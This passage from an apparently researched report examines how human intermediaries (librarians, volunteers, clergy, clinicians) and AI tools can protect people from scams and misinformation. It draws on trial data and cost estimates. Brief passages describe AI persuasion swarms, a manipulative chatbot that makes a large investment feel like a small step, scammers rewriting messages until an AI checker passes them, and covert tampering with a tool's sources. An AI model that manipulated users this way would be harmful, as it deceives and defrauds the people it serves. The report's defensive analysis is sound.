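Suppose the librarian spots 70% of false offers if the campaign hasn't reached her, but only 20% if it has. If c is the probability that it has reached her, then

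d = 0.7(1 − c) + 0.2c = 0.7 − 0.5c.

With the earlier values of p and q, asking stops helping when c reaches 0.4. When c is 0.6, d falls to 0.4 and the probability of a loss rises to 36%, compared with 30% for someone deciding alone. The librarian is as careful as before, but she has seen the same false evidence.

The relevant value of c may be higher than a campaign's overall reach suggests. A message that reaches one in ten people in a town might reach half the friends of anyone who has seen it, because friends belong to the same groups and follow the same channels. A campaign could also target likely advisers first. The politician and chief of staff in the scenario about powerful misaligned AI are an extreme case of this. People who ask the same AI model for a second opinion could also repeat its mistakes.

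Schroeder and colleagues describe the same problem in larger groups. The average of many people's judgements can be better than an expert's, but only if they judge independently. If a swarm supplies what they all read, people may count 20 opinions that all come from one source. They may then repeat what they read, so that even the real people in the group seem to confirm it.

### Second opinions and accountability

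Asking two people helps if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each adviser spots half of all false offers, and a warning from either one stops the loss. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 25% of false offers. Even if two endorsements raised the chance of accepting an offer to 70%, the probability of a loss would be 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5%, compared with 30% for someone deciding alone. But if both advisers rely on the same source and always make the same mistakes, they both miss the same half of false offers. The probability of a loss is then 35%, which is higher than for someone deciding alone.

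A good second adviser therefore has a different source of information from the first, even if the person seeking advice knows them less well. The librarian and the bank's fraud department are a better pair than two members of the same chat group. People can also ask advisers where they heard a claim. If a neighbour and a cousin both got it from Salt and Light, they count as one source.

Extra checks take time and produce more false alarms. If each adviser wrongly rejects 10% of honest offers, at least one of two independent advisers will reject about 19% of them. That may be acceptable for a transfer of someone's life savings, which can usually wait a day, but it would be tiresome for a £20 purchase. Someone embarrassed about asking one person may also find it hard to ask two. Naming a second trusted contact for a bank account, from outside the family, would offer some protection against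 an abusive relative but give another person access to private matters.

Accountability can make trusted people harder to recruit. Before the Moldovan vote, the head of the church under Moscow urged priests to stay out of "political games", according to Radio Moldova. The rival church restated its long-standing ban on clergy joining parties or taking part in campaigns. A standing rule gives parishioners clear grounds for complaint, but it only helps if the church enforces it, and church leaders who supported the campaign would have little reason to do so.

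A ban on campaigning also restricts priests who sincerely hold a political view and have taken no money. Requiring clergy and community leaders to disclose outside payments and free trips would be narrower and let parishioners judge for themselves. Disclosure would help less with people like the Latin American researchers, who could have declared their salaries truthfully without knowing where the money came from. Better pay might also help. Reuters describes Moldovan priests who get by on selling candles and icons, so $1,200 was tempting.

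Online groups could require members to prove that they are real people, which would make a swarm more expensive to run. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger checks of this kind but point out that millions of people have no official identification, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may also need to stay anonymous to be safe. The researchers suggest letting people verify themselves privately and then post without giving their names. A local group could more easily admit only people whom an existing member has met in person. That would keep out most invented neighbours, but also some real newcomers who don't yet know anyone.

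## Could there be enough intermediaries to reach everyone?

There will never be enough trained intermediaries to answer every persuasive message an AI can write, but there could be enough to help with the few decisions each year that put someone's savings or safety at risk. That second goal may be realistic mainly because most people already know someone who could spare 20 minutes. People with nobody to ask are much harder to reach, and existing programmes tend to miss them.

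### How many would a million people need?

The 14 CyberGuardians in north-east England reached about 820 people in nine months, an average of 59 each. At that rate, reaching a million people in the same time would take about 17,000 CyberGuardians. But 350 of the 820 heard the advice second-hand. Each CyberGuardian spoke directly to an average of 34 people, so advising a million people directly would take about 30,000.

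Volunteers reach fewer people when they give each person more help. The charity Age UK runs a programme in which "Digital Champions" teach older people to use phones, tablets and online services. *Digital Champion Programme (Cohort 2) Evaluation report* (Donaldson and Lyon, 2026) counts 284 champions, some of them paid staff, between June 2024 and November 2025. The programme reached 34,691 people through talks and events but gave direct help to only 4,118, or 14.5 per champion.

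Teaching in groups saves teachers' time. In the Bihar trial, about 23 students in each village shared six hours of lessons, so the course used about 15 minutes of classroom teaching per student. That figure leaves out the teachers' travel and training, and the work of the staff who reminded families about each session. Amar and colleagues assigned each teacher six to nine classes, or about 140 to 210 students.

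| Programme | Length | People reached per helper | Helpers needed for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar course | 14 weeks | 140–210 students | 4,800–7,200 |
| CyberGuardians, including second-hand advice | 9 months | 59 | 17,000 |
| CyberGuardians, direct advice only | 9 months | 34 | 30,000 |
| Age UK, direct help | 18 months | 14.5 | 69,000 |
| PEN America | 9 months | 2.6 conversations | 385,000 |

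These figures measure contact with people, not whether it protected them, and the programmes taught different things. The figures also rest on the optimistic assumptions that the last volunteer to join would be as active as the first and that no two volunteers would talk to the same people.

Recruiting more volunteers doesn't always mean helping more people. Age UK's *Digital Champion Programme interim evaluation cohort 1* reports that the programme's earlier round recruited 454 volunteers, above its target of 330, but gave skills sessions to 6,203 people instead of the planned 7,048. In the later round, demand exceeded capacity in some places, and people lost interest when they had to wait up to seven weeks. Help that slow would come too late for a scam like the one aimed at the retired woman, which would be over by five o'clock.

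Publicity reaches far more people, but few of them act on it. PEN America funded a WhatsApp course by Factchequeado, a Spanish-language fact-checking organisation. Posts about the course reached 106,000 accounts on Facebook and 25,000 on Instagram, and 260 people enrolled.

### What a conversation costs

Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation. Ordinary survey workers earned £12 an hour, or £2.80 per conversation. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 percentage points and the survey workers by 4.7, so each point cost about £4.70 in wages with canvassers and 60p with survey workers. If protecting people is similar to persuading them, a programme with little money should look for many ordinary people before it hires a few experts.

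An AI conversation costs much less. The AI wrote about 1,800 words in six replies of 294 words. If it processed 10,000 words in total, counting the conversation it had to reread before each reply, the cost would be 20p at an assumed price of £20 per million words. That is less than a hundredth of the canvasser's wages.

An AI is also always available. In the experiments, the website paired a smaller share of the listeners assigned to human persuaders than of those assigned to an AI, because a human had to be free at that moment. A county with one fraud adviser would have the same problem whenever two people called at once.

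### The libraries that already exist

Libraries show how much existing institutions could help. The *Public Libraries Survey* by the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), the US federal agency that funds libraries, covers about 9,000 public libraries with about 17,000 main buildings, branches and bookmobiles. IMLS also reports more than 800 million visits and more than 155 million registered users in 2023.

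If one staff member at each of the 17,000 library sites reached as many people as a CyberGuardian did, together they would reach about a million people in nine months, in a country of about 340 million. Libraries can help many more people if they answer questions from those who already visit. Each site has about 9,100 registered users on average. If one in ten brought in a suspicious message each year, and each message took 15 minutes, the average site would spend a little over four hours a week on them. A large city branch could probably manage that, but a bookmobile with one driver could not.

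Libraries can't assume they will keep their current staff. Nomer (2026), in *Kansas librarians tell their story as Trump administration looks to eliminate federal funding*, reports a proposal to cut nearly all funding for the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS) in next year's budget. The agency's grants provide about 30% of the Kansas State Library's budget. The proposal isn't final, and in September the agency was still inviting applications for 2027 grants (IMLS, *The Institute of Museum and Library Services is Accepting Fiscal Year 2027 Grant Applications*). After the midterm elections, Lisa Varga wrote in American Libraries' *What the Election Results Mean for Libraries* (2026) that the new Congress offers libraries opportunities if their supporters keep speaking up.

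In-person help can also disappear suddenly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, libraries closed their buildings and moved services online, then gradually reopened (IMLS, 2026). Anyone who relied on a librarian because they had no internet access would have lost that help when the buildings closed.

### People with nobody to ask

Programmes that work through social ties tend to reach people who already have many such ties, as Nicholson found with the CyberGuardians. Fewer than half of people in the US are registered library users, and some of those probably haven't visited for years.

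Age UK had the same difficulty. About 40% of the people it contacted came through events hosted by other organisations, such as coffee mornings, church groups and lunch clubs. Staff found people more open in these familiar places, but the events missed people who never leave home. Stalls in public places did worse because passers-by assumed the charity wanted money. Doctors' surgeries, which may be one of the few places that isolated people still visit, worked well once staff had got to know the practice managers.

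It is also hard to know in advance who needs help most. Donaldson and Lyon found that the risk of being left behind by technology depended less on demographic group than on a mix of health, confidence and life circumstances, which often became clear only after someone had started getting help. A council therefore can't rely on a list of residents over 75 to decide where to send volunteers.

Some people will always need help. Donaldson and Lyon describe a small group who were unlikely ever to use technology independently, because of cognitive impairment, anxiety, poor health or choice. Suppose that 900,000 people need one 15-minute conversation a year and another 100,000 need a half-hour visit every month. The conversations would take 225,000 hours a year and the visits 600,000, so a tenth of the people would need nearly three quarters of the time. Programmes that report only the number of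 people reached have an incentive to neglect those who need regular visits.

Schools could reach almost every child, but not the adults who need help now. Schoenberger reports this concern about the Bihar course, and a worry that politicians who benefit from false information may not want to teach children to recognise it. In The Wire's *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation*, Amar cites a UNESCO report that found fewer than half of 194 member states had formally included media literacy in their education systems. The barriers included a lack of dedicated funding and poor teacher training.

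### Choosing whom to train

A programme can reach more people by training those who are best placed to pass information on. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2014) tested whether villagers in India could identify these people. The researchers told three to five households in each of 213 villages that anyone who called a free number would have a chance to win a mobile phone, or otherwise receive some cash. They then counted the calls.

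| Who heard the news first | Villages | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| People whom villagers named as good at spreading information | 71 | 11.7 |
| Randomly chosen households | 71 | 8.1 |
| Respected village elders | 71 | 6.9 |

A town that trained only its clergy and councillors might therefore do worse than one that chose people at random, at least for spreading news. Asking residents to name people who would be good at it takes little effort and doesn't require mapping the town's friendships.

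The people whom villagers name aren't necessarily those with the most friends. Banerjee and colleagues use a measure called diffusion centrality, which is the expected number of times that people hear a piece of news that starts with a particular person. If **g** is a table showing who talks to whom, q is the chance that someone passes the news to a given contact in one round of conversation, and T is the number of rounds, the scores are

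DC = [q**g** + (q**g**)² + … + (q**g**)ᵀ] · **1**,

where multiplying by **1** adds up how often everyone hears it.

Suppose q is 0.5 and the news travels for two rounds. Ann has ten friends who talk only to her. On average, five of them hear the news in the first round and she hears it back 2.5 times in the second, for a score of 7.5. Beth has four friends, each of whom talks to her and to ten other people. Her score is 4 × 0.5 for the first round plus 44 × 0.25 for the second, or 13. Beth is the better person to train, even though Ann has more friends.

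Villagers don't need to do this calculation. Banerjee and colleagues show mathematically that people who count how often they hear each person's news will eventually rank others correctly. In 33 villages where the researchers had already mapped the network, the people villagers named consistently ranked in the top quarter for diffusion centrality.

The CyberGuardian figures give a rough idea of how far word of mouth might extend a programme. The 470 people who received direct advice told another 350, or about 0.74 each. If each new group passed the advice on at the same rate, the total would level off at about 1,840 people, or 131 per CyberGuardian. Reaching a million people would then take about 7,600 CyberGuardians. This estimate is optimistic, because people forget or garble advice and often pass it to friends who have already heard it.

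### Facts and habits

Hearing about a free phone once is enough to make someone call. Banerjee and colleagues chose news that didn't require much trust, and they note that endorsements from others may matter more when people are unsure whether to act. A warning that banks never ask customers to move money to a "safe" account may spread after a single conversation. But hanging up on someone who sounds official feels rude, so people may need to hear from several friends who do it before they do it themselves. Network researchers call it complex contagion when a behavior spreads only after people hear about it from several others.

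The difference affects where a programme should put its volunteers. Suppose everyone has five close friends, all in the same social group, and there is enough money to train a fifth of the population. The programme could spread the training evenly, or it could train half the people in 40% of the groups and nobody in the others. These are the shares of people who would end up with trained friends:

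| Trained friends | Training spread evenly | Training concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | 39% |
| At least two | 26% | 33% |

Spreading the training evenly reaches far more people if one contact is enough, but concentrating it works slightly better if people need two. Concentrating it also leaves 60% of the groups with no training. A fraud campaign could do both by sending a simple warning everywhere and concentrating its practice sessions in a few choirs or apartment blocks. Banerjee and colleagues tested only the spread of simple news in villages of about a thousand people, so the idea that their method could change habits in a city is an inference.

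### The pledge that made little difference

A programme can sign up many people and still achieve almost nothing. Vote Rev's *High-traffic pledge collection* (2024) describes a trial before the 2022 US midterm elections. Canvassers on college campuses and in other busy places asked passers-by to promise to remind up to five friends to vote. In total, 30,838 people pledged to remind 126,692 friends. The organisers randomly chose about half of them to get text messages reminding them of their promise, and some also got a handwritten letter.

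Turnout was only 0.3 percentage points higher among friends of the people who got reminders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024), the academic article on the trial, concludes that sending the reminders was not an effective use of resources. Everyone in the trial had made the pledge, so the result measures the effect of the reminders, not of the pledge. Some people in the comparison group may have reminded their friends anyway, although Vote Rev doubts this explains much of the result.

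Vote Rev thinks that a short chat with a stranger didn't make people care enough to follow through. When it surveyed them after the election, fewer than 1% replied. The canvassers worked more than 9,200 hours and collected about 3.5 pledges an hour. Some entered false pledges, even though Vote Rev had not set quotas or paid them per pledge, and one organised group skipped work and made up hundreds. An anti-fraud programme that judged its success by the number of conversations its volunteers reported would be just as easy to cheat.

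A version in which people messaged their friends on the spot did increase turnout in a later election in Georgia. Users of the Outvote app also messaged their friends straight away, and their messages seem to have worked. A library class on scams could copy this by asking everyone to call a relative before they leave.

### Central scripts and local people

A large programme needs standard materials, but these could make volunteers sound less like friends. The evidence on this is indirect. PEN America hired a local organiser in each city and concluded that the same programme would have to differ between Dallas and Phoenix. Corey Harris went to the Phoenix workshop because he trusted the organiser there. In Miami, one local contact complained that "nothing is getting done" in many conversations with national organisations.

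But a personal message can still work when it's scripted. Outvote users mostly sent the app's default text, and it still seems to have raised turnout. Local knowledge may matter more for recruiting volunteers and for longer conversations, in which people ask questions that a script doesn't cover. Central scripts also carry a security risk, because every volunteer repeats any mistake in the script, and a scammer who reads the script can prepare an answer.

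### Every message or only the big decisions?

One view is that human effort can't keep up with automated persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week. If 300 million of them each needed one 14-minute conversation a week with a person, that would take 70 million hours, or two million people working 35 hours a week. An AI company could double its chatbot conversations by buying more computing power, while a volunteer programme would need another two million people.

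The other view is that intermediaries need to cover only high-stakes decisions and the most exposed people. Suppose each adult in a town of 50,000 adults makes two decisions a year that could cost them a lot of money, and talking over each decision takes 20 minutes. If the town hired people for these conversations, it would need about 20 full-time staff. If residents asked each other instead, each would spend 40 minutes a year helping someone else. The town would then need staff only for people with nobody to ask. If that was one resident in ten, two full-time staff would be enough.

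The calculation is encouraging, but it assumes that friends give good advice and respond before the money is sent. People also have to recognise that a decision is important. A manipulative chatbot may try to prevent this by making a large investment feel like the next small step.

For fraud, the second view is more convincing, because a scam usually ends in a payment that someone can interrupt. It is less convincing for political persuasion. A voter may change their mind over many harmless-looking conversations, none of which would prompt them to call a friend. Small changes in many voters can decide a close election, and intermediaries who focus on big decisions would probably miss this kind of influence.

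### Training staff or recruiting volunteers

The cheapest way to add capacity is to train people who already deal with the public, as the BankSafe course does for bank staff. *Bridging the Cyber Safety Gap* describes a free Irish course that prepares adult educators to teach cyber safety, with ten classroom activities for learners of varying ability. The developers revised its language and design after 11 educators kept diaries about using it. Librarians from across County Donegal have already trained in cyber safety. One of them, Denzil Browne, told Donegal Culture's *Cyber Safety* that after years of helping people with email and passwords he had expected to learn little, but had found many gaps in his knowledge.

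Training two staff members for an hour at each of the 17,000 US library sites would take 34,000 hours, about what 21 full-time employees work in a year. A new corps of 17,000 volunteers would cost far more to run. Age UK had about 19 volunteer champions for each of its 15 local partners. If every 19 volunteers needed one full-time coordinator, the corps would need about 900 coordinators. Donaldson and Lyon found that local partners struggled to keep the volunteer model going after the funding ended.

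Training doesn't give staff more time, however. A librarian who can recognise a cloned voice still needs the four hours a week to help people, and the training is wasted if the branch closes. Short courses may also do too little, as the home visits in Gaya did. But *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) lists a series of WhatsApp corrections from a trusted civil-society organisation among the successful field experiments in South Asia. This suggests a cheap channel can work if the sender already has a good reputation.

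Existing staff are probably the better investment for urgent decisions, because they are already at the counter when someone comes in with a strange message. Volunteers could then concentrate on reaching people who never come in, through home visits, doctors' surgeries and housing blocks. Donaldson and Lyon found that older people were more likely to keep using technology when champions made it clear they could come back for help. A volunteer who visits an isolated person should therefore leave a phone number that somebody will answer.

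## Can AI tools make human intermediaries more effective?

AI tools have made tutors, clinicians and online peer supporters somewhat better at parts of their work, and in two trials the people who struggled most gained the most. None of these workers and volunteers were helping someone resist deception, so the case for giving such tools to librarians, pastors or neighbours rests mostly on inference from other jobs. Much as in those jobs, the intermediary would keep the relationship and decide what to say, while an AI would supply facts, draft replies or look for mistakes.

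### One exchange at the library desk

Suppose the librarian has an AI tool that can search the web. When the retired woman shows her the text message about the "safe" account, the librarian first makes sure the call has ended. She types the message into the tool, leaving out the woman's name and account details, and asks whether it matches a known scam. The answer is that it probably does, with links to three web pages.

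The librarian opens all three. One is the bank's fraud page, which warns that the bank never asks customers to move money to keep it safe, and another is a police notice about the same trick. The third is about something else, so she ignores it. She shows the woman the bank's page and explains in her own words why a thief would set a five o'clock deadline. Then the woman calls the number on her card.

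The tool can match the message to a common scam, but only the bank can check whether anyone has broken into the woman's account. Calling the bank would have protected her even if the tool had been wrong, so the tool may add little for a routine scam like this one. It would probably help more with an unfamiliar investment or a health claim, where there is no single number to call.

### Tutors and peer supporters

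*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early trial with 300 people from TalkLife, a platform where users support each other's mental health. The researchers gave these peer supporters basic training in empathy and asked them to answer ten real posts each. For a randomly chosen group, an AI suggested sentences to add or replace. Other TalkLife users preferred the AI-assisted replies 47% of the time and the unassisted ones 37%. An automated empathy score was 20% higher with the AI, and 39% higher among supporters who found the replies hard to write.

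The researchers ran the trial outside the platform for safety, so they couldn't tell whether the replies comforted anyone. Among supporters whose habits the researchers could classify, only 3% consulted the AI for every post and always used its suggestions, while 22% never consulted it.

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) measured how an AI tool for tutors affected their pupils. At a company that provides online maths tutoring to a school district in the southern United States, they randomly chose 388 of 783 tutors to get a button that suggested three replies to a pupil's mistake. The tutor could edit or ignore the suggestions. Pupils passed the short test at the end of the lesson in 66% of sessions with these tutors, compared with 62% of sessions with the others. Among the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% for those with the button and 56% for those without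 it.

The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, while coaching a teacher costs at least $4,800. The researchers found no significant improvement in year-end test scores, but one would have been hard to detect because the trial lasted only seven weeks and pupils switched between tutors with and without the tool.

A later trial gave the AI a larger role. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025), an AI drafted every message to a pupil, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it. The tutors sent 76% of the drafts almost unchanged. Pupils taught this way solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose tutors worked alone. With only 165 pupils in the trial, the 95% interval for that difference ran from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points.

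The tutors' edits give some idea of what a person adds. About 44% of the edits changed the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, and 20% changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which the AI couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions. A librarian who remembers twenty years of conversations with her patrons would presumably add more.

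AI can also help intermediaries practise conversations beforehand. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) tested this with 94 novice counsellors, who talked to simulated patients, and reported that AI feedback prevented a decline in empathy among those who received it. A pastor could practise with a simulated parishioner who is sure that an online investment is genuine, but practice without feedback might teach bad habits.

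### Clinicians who ignored good advice

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool that checks clinicians' work. The tool, AI Consult, reviews a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red warning but can overrule it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

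During the first month, clinicians who could see the AI tool's red warnings left them unresolved nearly as often as clinicians who couldn't. That changed only after Penda had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and told each one how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the group that couldn't see the warnings.

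Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the tool helped patients. They enrolled 9,691 Penda patients and again randomly assigned which clinicians had the tool. Reviewers judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

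Ignoring the tool may have been a bigger problem than trusting it too much. Reviewers considered 92% of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% and ignored 23%. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, so although the trial found that advice improved, it doesn't suggest that a similar tool would save time for busy library staff.

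Of these groups, TalkLife's peer supporters are the most like community intermediaries, because they typically have no training. The one benefit shown for them is that AI suggestions make their written replies more empathetic. The evidence from tutors and clinicians suggests that an AI could help a neighbour recognise a scam, or that a check on a librarian's advice would catch mistakes, but these are inferences.

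### Facts for a difficult conversation

Someone who wants to talk a friend out of a false belief needs facts that answer the friend's own reasons for holding it. AI debunking dialogues are good at supplying such facts. In the first experiments, published in 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a chatbot's replies to that evidence substantially reduced their belief. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that tested which parts of the dialogue matter.

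| Version of the dialogue (first experiment) | Fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one, although the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the others. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. The dialogue also worked on people who said most of their friends and family shared the belief.

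These results are encouraging for intermediaries because the facts seem to matter more than who presents them or how. A librarian could print one tailored message and go through it with a visitor, without having to win a long argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that people might be about as effective as the AI if they had comparable evidence. But they didn't test this, and AI-assisted coaching didn't make champion debaters significantly more persuasive.

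One conversation may not prepare someone for the next false claim. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI dialogues of about seven minutes on theories about recent events, including the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The dialogues made people less confident in their theories and less suspicious of a cover-up. But a month after the assassination, those who had discussed it with the AI were no less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later shooting at a church. A friend might need a new conversation with the person after each event.

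### Scam checkers, rumour lines and prebunking

An AI scam checker gives a verdict on a suspicious message that someone pastes into it, and a fact-checking line does the same for rumours forwarded through a messaging app. There is little evidence for using these tools through an intermediary. A purpose-built scam checker might do better than the safety filters that missed every romance-baiting conversation in tests by Gressel and colleagues, but it would still struggle with a friendly message that contains no sign of a scam. The recipient's sister could add what the message leaves out, such as that the boyfriend has cancelled every meeting and has now mentioned an investment.

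Intermediaries could also use these tools for people who can't use them alone. For example, a Fake News Cleaner volunteer could use Taiwan's rumour-checking chatbot to check a message on the spot for someone who doesn't know how to add the chatbot to their phone.

Two pilots by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) use AI for prebunking, which means preparing people for false claims before they encounter them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Prebunking?* (Cottica and Pop Ivanov, 2025) describes an app for young people in Bangladesh that is meant to predict rumours and explain common tricks in words they can pass on to older relatives. In the Mexican state of Zacatecas, another team designed an AI-supported workshop on false claims about crime that ordinary teachers could run, and compared it with one led by a human facilitator alone.

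Cottica and Pop Ivanov give no results for either pilot. The Bangladeshi idea resembles what seems to have happened in Bihar, where parents improved after their children took the library course. But if the app explained a rumour wrongly, its mistake would reach many families through people they trust.

### Letting Grok make the correction

Correcting someone is awkward, and the Bihar students remained reluctant to do it even after their course. On the social network X, users can call on the chatbot Grok instead of correcting someone themselves. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) examined 100 replies that corrected false claims about subjects such as vaccines and elections. Users wrote 50 of the corrections in their own words and called on Grok for the other 50. Within 24 hours, 36 of the corrections in users' own words had attracted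 at least one personal attack on the user, compared with none of the Grok corrections.

The gap is large, but the study was small and users chose for themselves whether to call on Grok. People who do so may be more polite or choose calmer discussions. Caramancion also counted replies that merely asked Grok whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. The study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

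If calling on an AI does reduce hostility, it could also help friends offline. When one friend offers to look something up together, both can read the answer without either losing an argument. But someone who can blame the AI for an unwelcome answer can also more easily avoid responsibility for a wrong one, and accountability is part of what makes a local person worth consulting.

### When the tool is wrong

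An AI that identifies most false claims can still fail to improve people's judgment of news. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, labeled four false and gave uncertain answers about the rest.

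People who saw ChatGPT's fact checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 13 percentage points. Human-written fact checks improved discernment by 18 points.

Newer tools are more accurate, but people still follow their wrong answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Some chatbots drew on left-leaning news outlets and others on right-leaning ones. The chatbots were right about 80–91% of the time. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after using a chatbot. The table gives the average change in each of the two experiments.

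| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| False | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict did about as much harm as a correct one did good. A tool therefore does more good than harm on true headlines only if it is right about them more often than wrong, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT was not. The newer chatbots easily meet that standard, but He and colleagues had instructed them to consult human fact-checking sites where possible. They might do worse on a local rumour or a new scam that no fact-checker has examined yet.

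### A trusted person as a mouthpiece

When an intermediary repeats whatever an AI tool produces, people trust the output because they trust the intermediary. This may be fine while the tool is accurate, but scammers can test their messages on a public tool and rewrite them until they pass. In the earlier model, the retired woman would accept 30% of false offers on her own and 60% of those the librarian endorsed. Suppose the librarian spots half of all false offers, and the tool spots 80% of ordinary ones but only 20% of those designed to fool it. These figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the librarian and the tool make independent mistakes.

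| How the librarian decides | Losses per 100 ordinary scams | Losses per 100 scams designed to fool the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 30 | 30 |
| Repeats the tool's verdict | 12 | 48 |
| Judges for herself too, and warns if either finds a problem | 6 | 24 |

The librarian should therefore form her own view before looking at the tool's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), whose data include the ChatGPT experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, similarly argues for combining human and AI judgements made independently. The drawback is more false alarms, as with any second adviser.

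Staying alert is hard when a tool is usually right. Google's tutoring AI made only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, so a tutor would read about 700 drafts for each one with an error. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills. Korom and colleagues found some evidence of the opposite. Clinicians with AI Consult gradually triggered fewer red warnings in the first place. They seem to have learned from the tool to avoid common mistakes, perhaps because it gave a reason with each warning.

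A widely used tool is also an attractive target for capture. Recruiting a priest influences one parish, but secretly changing a tool's sources or instructions could influence the patrons of every librarian who uses it. In experiments by He and colleagues, people mostly followed a chatbot's verdict even when its politics differed from their own, so they might not notice such a change.

### Sources, second opinions and "I don't know"

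Visible sources are useful only if someone opens them. The chatbots in those experiments linked to the articles they relied on, but participants still followed their wrong verdicts. Checking whether a cited page supports a claim is close to a librarian's ordinary work, so this safeguard suits libraries well, but it would be less reliable with a busy bank teller.

Checking an answer with a second AI model takes little effort, but models that search the same pages may repeat the same error. A librarian could choose tools that draw on different sources and investigate further when their answers disagree.

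Each added tool is also another place where private information can leak. Tutor CoPilot automatically removed names and sent only a short extract of each conversation to an outside AI service. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that phone numbers and personal stories could still get through, and that tutors preferred the suggestions when the AI saw more of the conversation. This tradeoff would be harder in a romance scam, where the best evidence may be months of messages that the victim doesn't want anyone to read. An intermediary could ask the victim's permission, then describe the pattern to the tool without uploading the messages.

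A tool that can answer "I don't know" should give fewer wrong verdicts, but people don't treat that answer as neutral. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in the headline rose by 9 percentage points. Its answers often included the words "It is possible that", which some readers may have taken as partial confirmation. In the later experiments, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, but in one of them it also lowered trust in true headlines.

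A human intermediary can also advise people on how to act under uncertainty. For example, a librarian who isn't sure whether an investment is genuine might say so, and tell the visitor to send no money until the regulator confirms that the seller has a licence.

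## Are AI advisers replacing the people we used to ask?

AI advisers have probably replaced some conversations with friends, relatives and professionals, but nobody knows how many. More people now ask chatbots about their health, work and relationships, but surveys rarely show whom they would have asked otherwise. In trials lasting five days to four weeks, AI advice changed how people felt about turning to others, though the evidence that it changed how much time they spent with others is weaker.

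### What would have happened without the chatbot

A man who asks a chatbot about a rash may be doing so instead of calling his sister, who is a nurse, in which case he has one fewer conversation with a person. The chatbot may also send him to a doctor he would not otherwise have seen, which adds a conversation. If he would otherwise have kept the question to himself or typed it into a search engine, getting an answer from the chatbot neither removes a conversation nor adds one.

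Usage figures don't show whether chatbots replace conversations with people or lead to more of them. Suppose surveys in two towns each find that 1,000 people asked a chatbot about a health worry. In the first town, 600 of them would otherwise have asked a relative, and 50 see a doctor because of the chatbot's answer, a net loss of 550 conversations with people. In the second, 50 would otherwise have asked a relative, and 200 see a doctor because of the answer, a net gain of 150.

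People's reasons for using chatbots offer some clues about whether they replace human advisers. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. In the June 2026 survey, 18% said they used them to get information they were uncomfortable talking about, and many of them might otherwise have asked nobody. The 22% who used chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis had already involved a professional. And 15% used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, which could lead to an extra visit or a cancelled one.

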